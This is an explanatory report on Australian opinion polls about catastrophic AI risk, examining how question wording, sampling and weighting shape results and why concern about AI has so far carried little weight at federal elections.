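# Australian public opinion on catastrophic AI risk and its weight at elections

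## What the polls measure: concern and electoral salience

Since 2023, polling companies, universities and think tanks have asked Australians about artificial intelligence (AI), including whether it could kill people on a very large scale. Most respondents voice concern about the technology. In the latest survey by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, 65 per cent thought that AI's potential risks outweighed its potential benefits, up from 52 per cent in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). But AI was not among the ten issues listed by the Australian Election Study, an academic survey of voters at every federal election since 1987, when it asked which had mattered most in 2025. *The 2025 Australian Federal Election* (Cameron, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36 per cent chose the cost of living,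 nearly three times the share of any other issue.

Both results can be accurate because they measure different things. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks them directly about an issue. Electoral salience is how much an issue influences people's votes compared with other issues. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable harm, with human extinction as the extreme case, through misuse (such as someone using AI to help build a biological weapon), accident or loss of human control.

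A person can be very worried about AI, bushfires and food prices at the same time, but salience, as just defined, depends on how important they consider each issue relative to the others. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers, explains that voters who start caring more about one issue may care less about others, since time and attention are limited. Dennison and Kriesi (2023), in *Explaining Europe's transformed electoral landscape*, cite psychological findings that people prioritise only a few issues at a time. This helps explain why salience can change so fast. In 2016, over 80 per cent of Germans listed immigration among their country's most important issues, up from less than 10 per cent two years earlier. A low ranking for AI today is therefore a poor guide to its ranking after a large and visible accident.

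A voter can be very concerned about AI but give it little weight at elections. She may think the danger is real but years away, and put immediate problems such as rent first. She may also see no difference between the parties on AI, so even strong concern gives her no reason to choose one over another. Conversely, a software entrepreneur with no fear of AI might vote for whichever party promises not to regulate it. Cameron and colleagues found the same gap between concern and salience on housing in the Australian Election Study. Among homeowners, 54 per cent called housing affordability "extremely important" to their vote, but only 4 per cent named it as their top issue.

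Political scientists disagree on how to measure salience. In *A review of public issue salience*, Dennison (2019) judged the concept underspecified and at times contradictory. Some researchers doubt that the importance people give an issue in surveys predicts their vote at all.

### Five kinds of question

Much of the apparent disagreement between polls comes from the form of the question. Margaret, an invented respondent, is a 58-year-old bookkeeper in Ballarat with a mortgage and a rising power bill. She has read a few articles about AI, thinks it could turn out very badly, would like the government to do something, and thinks about it for a few minutes a month. Five pollsters ring her in the same week.

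| Type of question | What the pollster asks | Margaret's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a statement | "AI could cause a catastrophe." Agree or disagree? | Agree |
| Rating each threat separately | How serious is each of these ten threats? | "Critical" for AI, and for five others |
| Choosing priorities from a list | Which three of these twelve issues matter most to your vote? | Cost of living, health, housing |
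| Forced choice | Do the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, or the benefits the risks? | The risks |
| Open-ended | What is the most important issue at this election? | "Power bills" |

The respondent answers every question honestly. A journalist who saw only her answers about AI would describe her as alarmed, but her answers about the election don't mention AI.

People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, especially on subjects they have not thought about much. The polling company Roy Morgan guarded against this in *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) by asking half the sample to respond to the statement in the title and the other half to its opposite, that AI solves more problems than it creates.

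When respondents rate each worry separately, they don't have to choose between them, so ratings tend to be high. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published by the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation, asked 2,010 adults in January 2026 about 17 worries about AI. At least 66 per cent were very or moderately concerned about each one. A scale of concern can also be applied to almost any subject. In December 2025, Essential Research's *Essential Report Omnibus Poll* used one four-point scale to measure concern about the effects of Santa Claus on children and, immediately afterwards, the effects of AI on children.

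Asking people to choose their priorities from a list comes much closer to measuring electoral salience, because they have to weigh issues against each other. But the Australian Election Study's list did not include AI, so no voter could have picked it, however frightened of it they were. The study listed issues that were widely debated during the campaign, so AI's absence is evidence about the campaign and only indirectly about voters.

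In a forced choice, the pollster offers two opposed answers and no middle option. This gets an opinion from people who lean only slightly, but the headline number doesn't show how slight the lean was. When the Safe AI Campaign offered three approaches to regulating AI, 36 per cent wanted strict rules and 53 per cent a balanced approach. The pollsters then asked the balanced group which way they leaned, "even if only slightly", and support for strict rules rose to 69 per cent, nearly half of it from people who had first chosen the balanced approach.

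These four types are all prompted questions, in which the pollster names the issue or offers it in a list. In an open-ended question, respondents answer in their own words, and the pollster later sorts the answers into categories. Removing the prompt can change the results substantially. In the Safe AI Campaign's sample, 68 per cent were concerned about AI "becoming conscious, and surpassing our ability to control it". When the same people were asked to name the biggest risk of AI for themselves, 10 per cent gave an answer about loss of control. Part of that drop occurred because each person could express concern about 17 things but name only one as the biggest. Even so, the open question mentioned AI, which an open question about the election does not.

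Open-ended questions also have flaws. Good Authority notes that people asked to name the country's most important problem may name what they think other people care about, and that the answers mix up how important an issue is with how badly things are going.

### Samples, weights and the margin of error

Most Australian polls now run online. Essential Research surveys people who have signed up to an online panel. It sets quotas for age, gender and location, and turns people away once their group's quota is full. Roy Morgan ran its AI poll by SMS, which suits a few short questions, and received replies from 3,543 people over three days in October 2025. The Lowy Institute pays for a more expensive kind of panel. *Poll 2026* (Lyons-Jones, 2026) describes how the Social Research Centre recruited the panel's members at random, by telephone or address, instead of waiting for volunteers. The Australian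 Election Study draws its main sample at random from a national file of addresses.

No polling method produces a sample that exactly matches the country, so pollsters correct for the differences by weighting. If people over 65 make up 20 per cent of adults but only 10 per cent of a sample, the pollster counts each of their answers twice and everyone else's slightly less than once. The polling company Essential weights its samples by age, gender, location, education and vote at the previous election.

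Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) is a more elaborate form of the same correction. A survey might include only two young women with degrees in Tasmania, far too few to estimate that group's opinion reliably. Researchers using MRP fit a statistical model to the whole sample and use it to estimate the group's answer, partly from those two women and partly from other young people, other women, other graduates and other Tasmanians. They do this for every combination of characteristics, then average the estimates, weighting each by the number of such people in the census. The method helps most with small samples, but it can correct only for characteristics in the model.

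The margin of error shows how far a poll might stray from the truth purely because it reached some people and not others:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. About 95 of every 100 random samples will give a figure that differs from the true one by no more than the margin of error. For a sample of 1,000 in which half the respondents say yes, p × (1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, whose square root is about 0.0158. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way, so a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 47 to 53 per cent.

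Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. The margin is also larger for subgroups. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents vote for the Greens, the margin on their answers is nearly 10 points. The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), which University of Queensland researchers run, asks about catastrophe in the most detail. It had 933 respondents in 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The formula gives it a margin of 3.2 points before weighting, which widens the margin because some answers count for more than others. Essential's December 2025 poll had 1,030 respondents, but weighting reduced its effective sample size to 920.

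The margin of error for a change between two polls of similar size is about 40 per cent larger than the margin for either poll alone, because both figures have sampling error. Lowy's March 2026 poll of 2,013 respondents had a margin of 2.2 points, so a change between two such polls needs to exceed about 3 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The share who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose 12 points between 2024 and March 2026, well above that threshold. The further one-point rise by November was below it.

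None of this covers errors that come from wording. In January 2026 the Safe AI Campaign found that 46 per cent of Australians said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. Two months later, Lyons-Jones reported 64 per cent on nearly the same question in Lowy's poll. The 18-point gap is several times what chance could plausibly produce. The most likely cause is that 21 per cent of the Safe AI Campaign's respondents chose "unsure", while hardly any of Lowy's were undecided. The two polls also recruited people differently, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

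The formula also doesn't cover errors that come from who joins a panel, which are a particular concern in polls about AI. People who answer online surveys for small rewards probably spend more time online than most and may well use AI more. AI users are much less pessimistic about it, and only 34 per cent of them in the Safe AI Campaign's poll thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Volunteer panels would therefore understate concern, and weighting by age and region would not correct this. Random recruitment reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Only 6.5 per cent of the people invited to join Lowy's panel did so, and after dropouts and non-replies the overall response rate was 2.6 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the Australian Election Study.

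### Compulsory voting and preferences

Australian law requires citizens to vote. They elect the House of Representatives, whose 150 seats decide who governs, by numbering the candidates in order of preference. If no candidate wins more than half of the first preferences, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this until someone has a majority. The governing Labor Party won 94 seats at the last federal election, on 3 May 2025. Terms last at most three years, so the next election is due by 2028.

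Where voting is voluntary, a small group that cares intensely about one issue has an advantage because its members turn out while others stay at home. Compulsory voting in Australia reduces this advantage by bringing the others to the polls. Only 74 per cent of voters in 2025 said they would have voted if they did not have to, the lowest figure Cameron and colleagues have on record, so roughly a quarter might well not vote under a voluntary system. Few of them seem likely to follow AI policy.

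An issue therefore has to influence elections mainly by changing the order in which people number the candidates. Under preferential voting, Margaret could put a small party that campaigns on AI first and Labor second, and if the small party were eliminated, her vote would pass to Labor at full value. This would add to the small party's first-preference count but leave the winner of the seat unchanged. To change the winner, enough people like her would have to switch their preference between the final two candidates, or lift another candidate into the final two. In most seats the final two are Labor and the Liberal-National Coalition, the main conservative bloc, and a voter who wants to choose between them on AI needs to see some difference in what they offer. Many voters also choose mainly on grounds other than policy. In the Australian Election Study, 56 per cent said policy issues were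 their main consideration in 2025, and the rest named the parties as a whole, the local candidates or the leaders.

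## The Survey Assessing Risks from AI, 2024 and 2025

SARA's published questions are all about AI, so the survey can show how concerned Australians are about AI and what they want governments to do about it, but not how much either affects their votes.

### The 2024 survey

The University of Queensland and the research group Ready Research designed the 2024 survey. Between 18 January and 5 February, they questioned 1,141 adults online through a commercial panel, the Online Research Unit, with quotas for gender, age and state or territory. They then used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), with 2021 census data on sex, age, state or territory and education, to estimate the views of all Australian adults. The simple formula gives a margin of error of about 2.9 points, too small to matter for the results below. The census doesn't record how people vote or how often they use AI,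 so MRP could not correct for a panel that was unusual in either respect.

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the project. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent problems. This funding is a reason to read the survey's questions closely, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

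The best-known result is that 8 in 10 Australians agreed that preventing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The wording follows a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and signed by many AI scientists and company heads. Later accounts described the finding less precisely. In a summary for general readers, *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) wrote of "catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", a broader category than extinction. Startup Daily then ran their text under the title *80% of Australians are worried about AI posing an ‘existential risk’*, although people can agree that a danger deserves priority without worrying about it.

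Many respondents seem to have wanted extinction from AI treated as a global priority without expecting it to happen. About 1 in 3 said that AI was at least "moderately likely" to cause human extinction in the next 50 years. Even if all of them were among the 80 per cent who wanted it made a priority, roughly 47 per cent of Australians wanted this while rating extinction from AI less than moderately likely. However, one person may take "moderately likely" to mean a 10 per cent chance and another 50 per cent. Respondents also judged AI the third most likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of a pandemic or an asteroid. This ranking does not show how probable they thought any of the five was.

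The researchers also asked people to choose the top three priorities for the Australian government from a list of possible actions on AI. More people chose "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" than anything else. At least a quarter chose each of several others:

- requiring safety audits of AI models before release
- making AI companies liable for harms
- preventing AI from causing human extinction
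- reducing job losses from AI
- making sure people know when AI produced the content they see

Every option in the question was an AI policy, so a respondent who cared more about her power bill than about any of them would still have been asked to pick three. The result therefore shows which AI policy Australians would put first, but not how they rank AI among national issues. The most popular option was also very broad. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a "dangerous" outcome, so some who chose it may not have had mass death in mind. Extinction was a separate option, and fewer people picked it.

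Campaigners have overstated this result too. In an August release on Medianet (2024), advocates of an Australian AI safety institute wrote that "most respondents" had said the government should focus on preventing catastrophes. The researchers reported only that this was the most popular choice. Respondents each had three picks from a long list, so an option could come first even if well under half of them chose it.

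Respondents also rated their concern about 14 possible harms. They worried most about AI systems that are unsafe, untrustworthy or in conflict with human values. Other leading concerns were job losses, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. They were least concerned about AI-assisted surveillance and biased decisions. Opinion on AI in general was divided. About 4 in 10 supported its development and 3 in 10 opposed it, while about 4 in 10 expected it to do more good than harm and an equal share expected the opposite. Respondents agreed much more about regulation. According to Noetel and colleagues, 86 per cent wanted a new government body for AI, similar to the one that regulates medicines, and two-thirds would support a six-month pause in AI development to let regulators catch up.

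### The 2025 survey

The second survey had 933 respondents. According to the University of Queensland, the team compiled its technical report on 26 November 2025, so fieldwork must have finished by then. Michael Noetel, the psychologist who leads the project, announced the results in January 2026 but did not name a funder or give the fieldwork dates. He was arguing against the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, which wanted AI-specific regulation only as a last resort.

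Two of the questions asked people to choose between opposing positions. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 72 per cent thought the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and that 74 per cent worried it would regulate AI too little, while 26 per cent worried it would regulate too much. The last two figures add up to 100, so nobody could answer "about right" or "not sure". As with the Safe AI Campaign's forced choice on regulation, the 74 per cent shows which way Australians lean but not how many hold a firm view.

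Only 23 per cent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Asked what stops people using AI, 57 per cent cited privacy and 32 per cent cited distrust of the companies that make it. Noetel concludes that distrust holds back adoption and that regulation would help, and 9 in 10 respondents said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. But far fewer people named distrust of the companies as a barrier than lacked trust in them on safety. Many Australians apparently have a low opinion of AI companies but don't see it as an obstacle to using their products. If that opinion has so little effect on whether people use AI day to day, it may have even less effect on how they vote every three years.

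### The comparison with flying

The most quoted result is that 94 per cent of Australians expect AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel compares this standard with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times on the estimates of AI experts. For aviation, he uses a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year, which are consistent if airlines carry 4.5 billion passengers annually. For AI, he cites forecasts of a 2 to 12 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100.

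Noetel doesn't show how he turned those percentages into deaths, but one possible calculation comes close to both of his multiples. The percentages match those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and that Noetel and colleagues linked to in their 2024 article. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. They asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, about catastrophe and, in a separate question, about extinction.

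Suppose that extinction kills all 8 billion people, that a lesser catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of them, and that the risk is the same in each of the 75 years to 2100. Then:

expected deaths = (chance of extinction × 8 billion) + (chance of a lesser catastrophe × 800 million)

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
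| Chance of a lesser catastrophe | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30.4 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths from a lesser catastrophe | 14 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 592,000 | 4.16 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | about 3,950 | about 27,700 |

The yearly figure in the first column also fits Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, with about 320 people on each.

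About two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths come from extinction, which they gave a roughly 1 in 260 chance. If every catastrophe killed just a tenth of humanity, the multiple would fall from about 4,000 to about 1,500. Noetel also attributes the whole range from 2 to 12 per cent to people with proven forecasting records. In the tournament, that description fits the superforecasters, who gave the low figure, while the 12 per cent came from the AI experts. Even the superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two, and there is little evidence about how well anyone forecasts a new technology decades ahead.

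AI researchers' forecasts have also drawn criticism. A survey of 2,778 of them led to many headlines about a 5 per cent chance of human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. But the basic point of the comparison with flying doesn't depend on accurate forecasts. Even if the superforecasters' estimates were a hundred times too high, AI would still be about 40 times deadlier than flying in expectation.

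That is partly because aviation is an extremely strict standard. At 150 deaths a year, flying would kill 11,250 people over 75 years. AI could match that only if its chance of causing extinction by 2100 were below about 1 in 700,000, even if it never killed anyone in any other way. Nobody can measure a probability that small for a technology without precedent. Other dangers also fall short of the aviation standard. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, which the same calculation makes at least 500 times deadlier than flying.

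The comparison to daily crashes is misleading about timing. Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but the forecasts cover the rest of the century and include AI systems that nobody has built yet. Five crashes a day would kill people steadily and visibly, whereas the superforecasters gave a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people and a 98 per cent chance of none. The aviation figure, unlike the forecasts, comes from counting past deaths.

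The 94 per cent figure also has a looser meaning than the multiple of 4,000 suggests. "Expect" can mean "predict" or "demand", and Noetel's argument requires "demand". Few respondents can have known that the risk of dying on a flight is 1 in 30 million, and fewer still would have converted it into a limit on the chance of extinction. Most probably meant that AI should be very safe and that somebody should check. The survey supports that much, but the multiple comes entirely from the forecasts and the aviation records. If respondents had named a standard ten times less strict, the multiple would have been 400, though very few of them could have distinguished between the two standards.

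### Did the questions produce the concern?

When the researchers posted the 2024 results on a discussion forum for the effective altruism movement, one reader worried that the survey had "led people to express more concern than they feel". The reader thought the public's answers looked suspiciously like the views of specialists in existential risk. The reader was surprised that people feared large, abstract dangers more than familiar ones such as bias, and confused that they mostly supported AI's development while also wanting strict regulation and a pause. The criticism is more telling because it came from a community that takes AI catastrophe seriously and might have been expected to welcome the results.

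Noetel replied that he was not very surprised. Members of the public surveyed alongside the forecasting tournament had also given high estimates, around 5 per cent for AI. He doubted that most people, himself included, could judge probabilities between 0.001 and 10 per cent well. He suggested that the apparent contradiction arose because people like technology but want the government to protect them from the biggest threats, just as Australians support both buying nuclear-powered submarines and banning nuclear weapons. He said he did not know whether the answers would have changed if the survey had made the trade-offs more prominent, for instance by telling people what they would lose under a cautious policy. He asked for suggestions on how to do this.

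His first point is weak, because the tournament's public survey also used prompted questions and could have inflated concern in the same way. His explanation of the contradiction is more convincing, and the 2024 answers give him some further support. If respondents had simply agreed with every alarming suggestion, they would have rated surveillance and bias as highly as unsafe AI, and opponents of AI development would probably have outnumbered supporters. Leading questions tend to raise all the answers together, so how people ranked the risks is more trustworthy than their level of concern about any one risk.

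The 2025 survey did include trade-offs. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending human lifespans by 20 years.

These questions meet part of the objection, since respondents had to give something up, at least on paper. But the delay question has respondents assume its most contested premises, that the risk is 5 per cent and that waiting would cut it by nine-tenths. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero could still favour the delay, because the question asks what she would want if those numbers were right. On those numbers, the delay is clearly worthwhile. If a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, reducing its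 probability by 4.5 percentage points saves at least 36 million lives in expectation. Noetel's own doubt about small probabilities also applies here, because a person who has no feel for the difference between 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent may register only that a delay makes the world safer.

The question also required no sacrifice from respondents. Ten years without more advanced AI might mean slower medical research or lower wage growth, but those losses are remote, and nobody had to picture them affecting their own household. The question about climate change and lifespans offered large, concrete benefits, and opinion was much more evenly split. The two questions differ in other ways, including the size of the risk, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of trade-offs. But the contrast suggests that people do answer differently when they can see what they would be giving up.

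A better test would split respondents at random, asking half whether they support a delay and the other half whether they would support it if it cost them, for example, $20 a week in income. The difference between the groups would show how much support falls when a delay has a personal cost. This would still not measure electoral salience, but it would come closer than anything in SARA's published results.

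### No trend between the two surveys

No headline question from 2024 appears among the headline results for 2025, so the two surveys do not show whether concern has risen or fallen. Two-thirds of respondents supported a six-month pause in 2024, and 80 per cent supported a ten-year delay in 2025. The gap of about 13 points is too large to be sampling error, but the difference in wording could easily account for it. The pause was meant to give regulators time to catch up, while the delay came with a promised tenfold reduction in risk.

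Academic Jobs' *UQ Reveals Australia's AI Safety Gap is 4000 Times Bigger Than Thought* mentions a "13% drop" in support for unchecked AI development, but gives neither the question nor the years compared. The article also explains the 4,000-fold gap by failure rates per use of an AI system, which is not how Noetel calculated it. The 13% figure is too poorly documented to use. Roy Morgan asked its question about extinction in both 2023 and 2025, and the share of Australians who see a risk within twenty years rose from 20 to 25 per cent.

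## National polls on AI extinction, threats and benefits

### Extinction within twenty years

In August 2023 and October 2025, Roy Morgan asked Australians whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", using the same wording and allowing only a yes or no answer. In 2023, 20 per cent of 1,481 people said yes, according to Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023). In 2025, 25 per cent of 3,543 did. Roy Morgan ran the 2023 poll with the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian group that wants the government to ban the development of dangerous AI, but named no partner for the 2025 poll.

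Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The margin of error is 2.04 points for the 2023 figure and 1.43 for the 2025 figure, and the two combine like this:

margin for the difference = √(2.04² + 1.43²) = 2.5 points

The rise was twice the margin of error. Weighting widens that margin, but chance would become a plausible explanation only if weighting cut each sample's effective size to a quarter of its nominal size. Essential's weighting in December 2025 reduced its effective sample size by about a tenth.

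Roy Morgan also changed the age range, from 16 and over to 18 and over. People aged 16 and 17 make up about 3 per cent of those aged 16 and over, so even if all of them had said no in 2023, the figure for adults would have been only 20.6 per cent. In 2025 the question also came after two new ones about how AI affects respondents personally, a subject on which they were slightly more positive about AI. The new questions therefore seem more likely to have lowered the 2025 figure than raised it.

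The rise is probably real, but it is hard to know what people meant by yes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent could truthfully say yes, while someone who puts it at 5 per cent might say no because it probably won't happen. Roy Morgan's chief executive, Michele Levine, described the 2023 result as one in five Australians being "so concerned" that they saw a "real risk" of extinction, though Roy Morgan hadn't asked respondents how concerned they were or how big they thought the risk was.

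Scepticism about AI and belief that it poses a risk of extinction overlap only partly. In 2023, 28 per cent of those who thought AI creates more problems than it solves saw a risk of extinction, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. In 2025, women were more likely than men to think AI creates more problems than it solves (69 per cent to 61 per cent), but no more likely to see a risk of extinction. People over 65 were the most sceptical age group but the least likely to see a risk of extinction, at 21 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 25 to 34. The state figures are too noisy to use. The share of Tasmanians who saw a risk of extinction fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 15 per cent in 2025, but a proportional sample would have included only about 30 Tasmanians in the first poll.

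Roy Morgan asked respondents to explain their view of AI in their own words before it mentioned extinction. Among those who thought in 2025 that AI creates more problems than it solves, the five most common reasons were the loss of critical thinking and creativity (20 per cent), inaccurate answers (19 per cent), environmental harm (18 per cent), misinformation and deepfakes (17 per cent) and job losses (14 per cent). Extinction was not among them. These figures add up to 88 per cent, so if Roy Morgan put each answer in a single category, at most 12 per cent gave any other reason.

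The question is about problems AI "creates", which steers people towards present problems rather than future ones. In 2023 the most common reason was job losses, followed by the need for regulation and the potential for misuse. By 2025 many of the complaints were about problems people had run into while using AI, such as made-up facts. Over those two years, the reasons became more everyday even as more people came to see a risk of extinction.

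### Self-aware AI and existential threats

The Essential Report (2025) found that 67 per cent of respondents in November 2025 were concerned about the development of self-aware AI. Essential's archive lists the question under "Concern for existential threats", with tags for climate change, pandemics, the economy and international relations, so respondents apparently rated AI alongside other large dangers.

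Self-awareness is a poor proxy for danger, though, since a self-aware AI might be harmless and one with no inner life could help someone build a biological weapon. Some respondents may have been thinking of films in which a machine turns on its makers, and others may simply have found the idea creepy. The Safe AI Campaign's item on AI becoming conscious and escaping human control has a related flaw because it combines two fears. Someone who takes loss of control seriously but doesn't believe machines could become conscious has no good way to answer. The item ranked sixteenth of the 17 worries.

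The Minderoo Foundation asked more directly in August 2025, through an online Talbot Mills poll of 2,004 adults. According to Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025), 59 per cent agreed that "AI is an existential threat to humankind", including only 27 per cent who agreed strongly. The statement was one of nine about risk, all worded so that agreeing meant being wary of AI, which probably raised the figure.

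Fear of losing control of AI did not grow over the next five months. Concern about conscious, uncontrollable AI fell from 71 to 68 per cent, and the share who named loss of control as AI's biggest risk fell from 12 to 10 per cent. Both falls are about as large as sampling error alone could produce.

### AI as a weapon

More Australians worry about what other people might do with AI. In July 2025, the National Security College at the Australian National University (ANU) asked respondents to rate 15 threats that might arise over the next decade. The use of AI to attack Australians or Australian businesses ranked first, with 77 per cent rating it a moderate or major threat, according to Canberra Daily's *ANU*. The next four were nearly tied with it: a severe economic crisis (75 per cent), disruption to critical supplies (74), disinformation (73) and foreign interference (72).

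For each of six threats, including AI-enabled attacks, between 85 and 89 per cent of respondents thought it more likely than not to materialise within five years, according to Australian Security Magazine's *Two in three Australians worried about national security, ANU study finds*. That is more than three times the share who told Roy Morgan that AI presents a risk of extinction. But AI-enabled attacks include crimes such as cloning a manager's voice to get an invoice paid, so a respondent could be nearly certain of them without having mass death in mind.

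The college surveyed people again in February 2026, two months after a terrorist attack at Bondi in Sydney. It found that 64 per cent were worried about national security, up from 50 per cent in July, and 72 per cent rated terrorism a serious threat, up from 55 per cent in November 2024. Australian Security Magazine gives no February figure for AI, so it is unclear whether AI kept its narrow lead. The rise in concern about terrorism suggests how much a single event can change the way people rate threats.

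The Lowy Institute also asks Australians to rate threats, but its 2026 list did not include AI. Cyberattacks from other countries ranked first among the 13 threats in *Threats to Australia's vital interests* (2026), with 62 per cent of respondents calling them critical, while 49 per cent said the same of climate change and 45 per cent of infectious disease.

Two of the threats appear on both lists in slightly different words, so one poll's figures can be roughly converted to the other's. An economic crisis scored 75 per cent with the college and 60 per cent with Lowy, and foreign interference scored 72 and 56. Lowy's stricter test, whether a threat is "critical", seems to lower the figures by about 15 points. If the same gap applied to AI-enabled attacks, about 62 per cent would call them critical, the same share as for cyberattacks. This estimate is rough because the polls were eight months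 apart and opinion may have shifted.

### Risks against benefits

The Lowy Institute also asks a separate question about AI. In *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), respondents chose whether its potential benefits or its risks to society were greater. The share choosing the risks rose from 52 per cent in 2024 to 64 per cent in March 2026, while the share choosing the benefits fell from 45 to 34 per cent. Neelam, in *Artificial intelligence*, reported that 55 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 thought the benefits were greater in 2024, compared with 36 per cent of those aged 60 and over. In 2026, Lowy found that opinion had shifted against AI across age groups. If the youngest group shifted as much as the others, most of them no longer think the benefits are greater.

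The question doesn't mention catastrophe, and people can choose "risks" because of deepfakes or job losses. It is a measure of general mood.

The newest figure, 65 per cent, appeared in November 2026. Warnings about AI had multiplied in September, and on 12 October the Lowy Institute's online magazine published *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet*, which called for better ways to detect and report AI misbehaviour. Xinhua gave no fieldwork dates for the survey, so it may have come before or after the warnings. If it came after, the warnings did little to change the overall balance. With a sample of about 2,000, a true rise of more than about 4 points since March would be unlikely. But the warnings could have had an effect that the survey question couldn't detect, because someone who went from mild unease to terror would have chosen "risks" both times.

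The Lowy, Roy Morgan and Safe AI Campaign polls ask different questions, but all three are consistent with a rise in concern that was mostly over by late 2025. The share who told Roy Morgan that AI creates more problems than it solves rose from 57 per cent in August 2023 to 65 per cent in October 2025, close to Lowy's figure since then. In the Safe AI Campaign's surveys of August 2025 and January 2026, 46 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits both times, and the share who thought AI was moving too fast went from 64 to 63 per cent.

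Support for strict rules, however, kept growing. Between August 2025 and January 2026, the share of the Safe AI Campaign's respondents who chose them outright rose from 28 to 36 per cent, and the share who either chose them or leaned that way rose from 64 to 69 per cent. Both increases are larger than sampling error. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) describes growing calls for urgency in its focus groups.

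Answering a long questionnaire about AI may itself make people want stricter rules. In August 2025, Talbot Mills asked about regulation early in the survey and again near the end, after respondents had heard more information. Support for strict rules rose from 28 to 35 per cent, almost as much as it rose between August and January. Participants in focus groups that winter also became more negative about AI as they talked. These results don't undermine the trend from August to January, which compares people's first answers in each survey.

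Fear of losing control of AI accounts for only part of this support. In August, Talbot Mills asked the 584 people who had first chosen strict rules what their main reason was. The most common answer was public safety in general, at 31 per cent. Another 18 per cent, or about 5 per cent of the whole sample, wanted to prevent a loss of control.

The sponsor's summary doesn't match the data precisely. In *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, written for the Minderoo Foundation, Calabrese (2026) said that "most" Australians say the risks outweigh the benefits, but only 46 per cent did. He also listed job losses, privacy breaches and criminal misuse as the top concerns. When people named AI's biggest risk in their own words, job losses came first at 22 per cent, followed by misinformation and privacy at 15 per cent each and criminal misuse at 11. But on the list of 17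 worries, misinformation and criminal misuse tied for first at 84 per cent, with job losses at 77.

### Comparing the wordings

| Pollster | Date | Sample | Sponsor or partner | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan | August 2023 | 1,481 | Campaign for AI Safety | Does AI present a risk of human extinction in two decades? Yes or no | 20% yes |
| Roy Morgan | October 2025 | 3,543 | None named | Same | 25% yes |
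| Talbot Mills | August 2025 | 2,004 | Minderoo Foundation | AI is an existential threat to humankind. Agree or disagree? | 59% agree |
| Essential | November 2025 | About 1,000 | None named | Concern about self-aware AI | 67% concerned |
| Talbot Mills | January 2026 | 2,010 | Minderoo Foundation | Concern about conscious AI that we can't control | 68% concerned |
| ANU National Security College | July 2025 | Part of 12,000 over two waves | Own survey | Seriousness of AI-enabled attacks over the next decade | 77% moderate or major |
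| Talbot Mills | January 2026 | 2,010 | Minderoo Foundation | Do risks or benefits outweigh? "Unsure" offered | 46% risks |
| Lowy Institute | March 2026 | 2,013 | Own survey | Do risks or benefits outweigh? No middle option | 64% risks |
| Lowy Institute | Reported November 2026 | Not reported | Own survey | Same | 65% risks |

The answers range from the 25 per cent who saw a risk of extinction within twenty years to the four-fifths in SARA who wanted preventing extinction made a global priority. Only two months apart from the 25 per cent result, another poll found that 59 per cent agreed that AI is an existential threat. Agreeing with a statement is a very different task from making a prediction. Margaret, the invented bookkeeper, could agree with the statement because AI sounds dangerous and still answer no to Roy Morgan's question because she doesn't expect AI to kill everyone by 2045.

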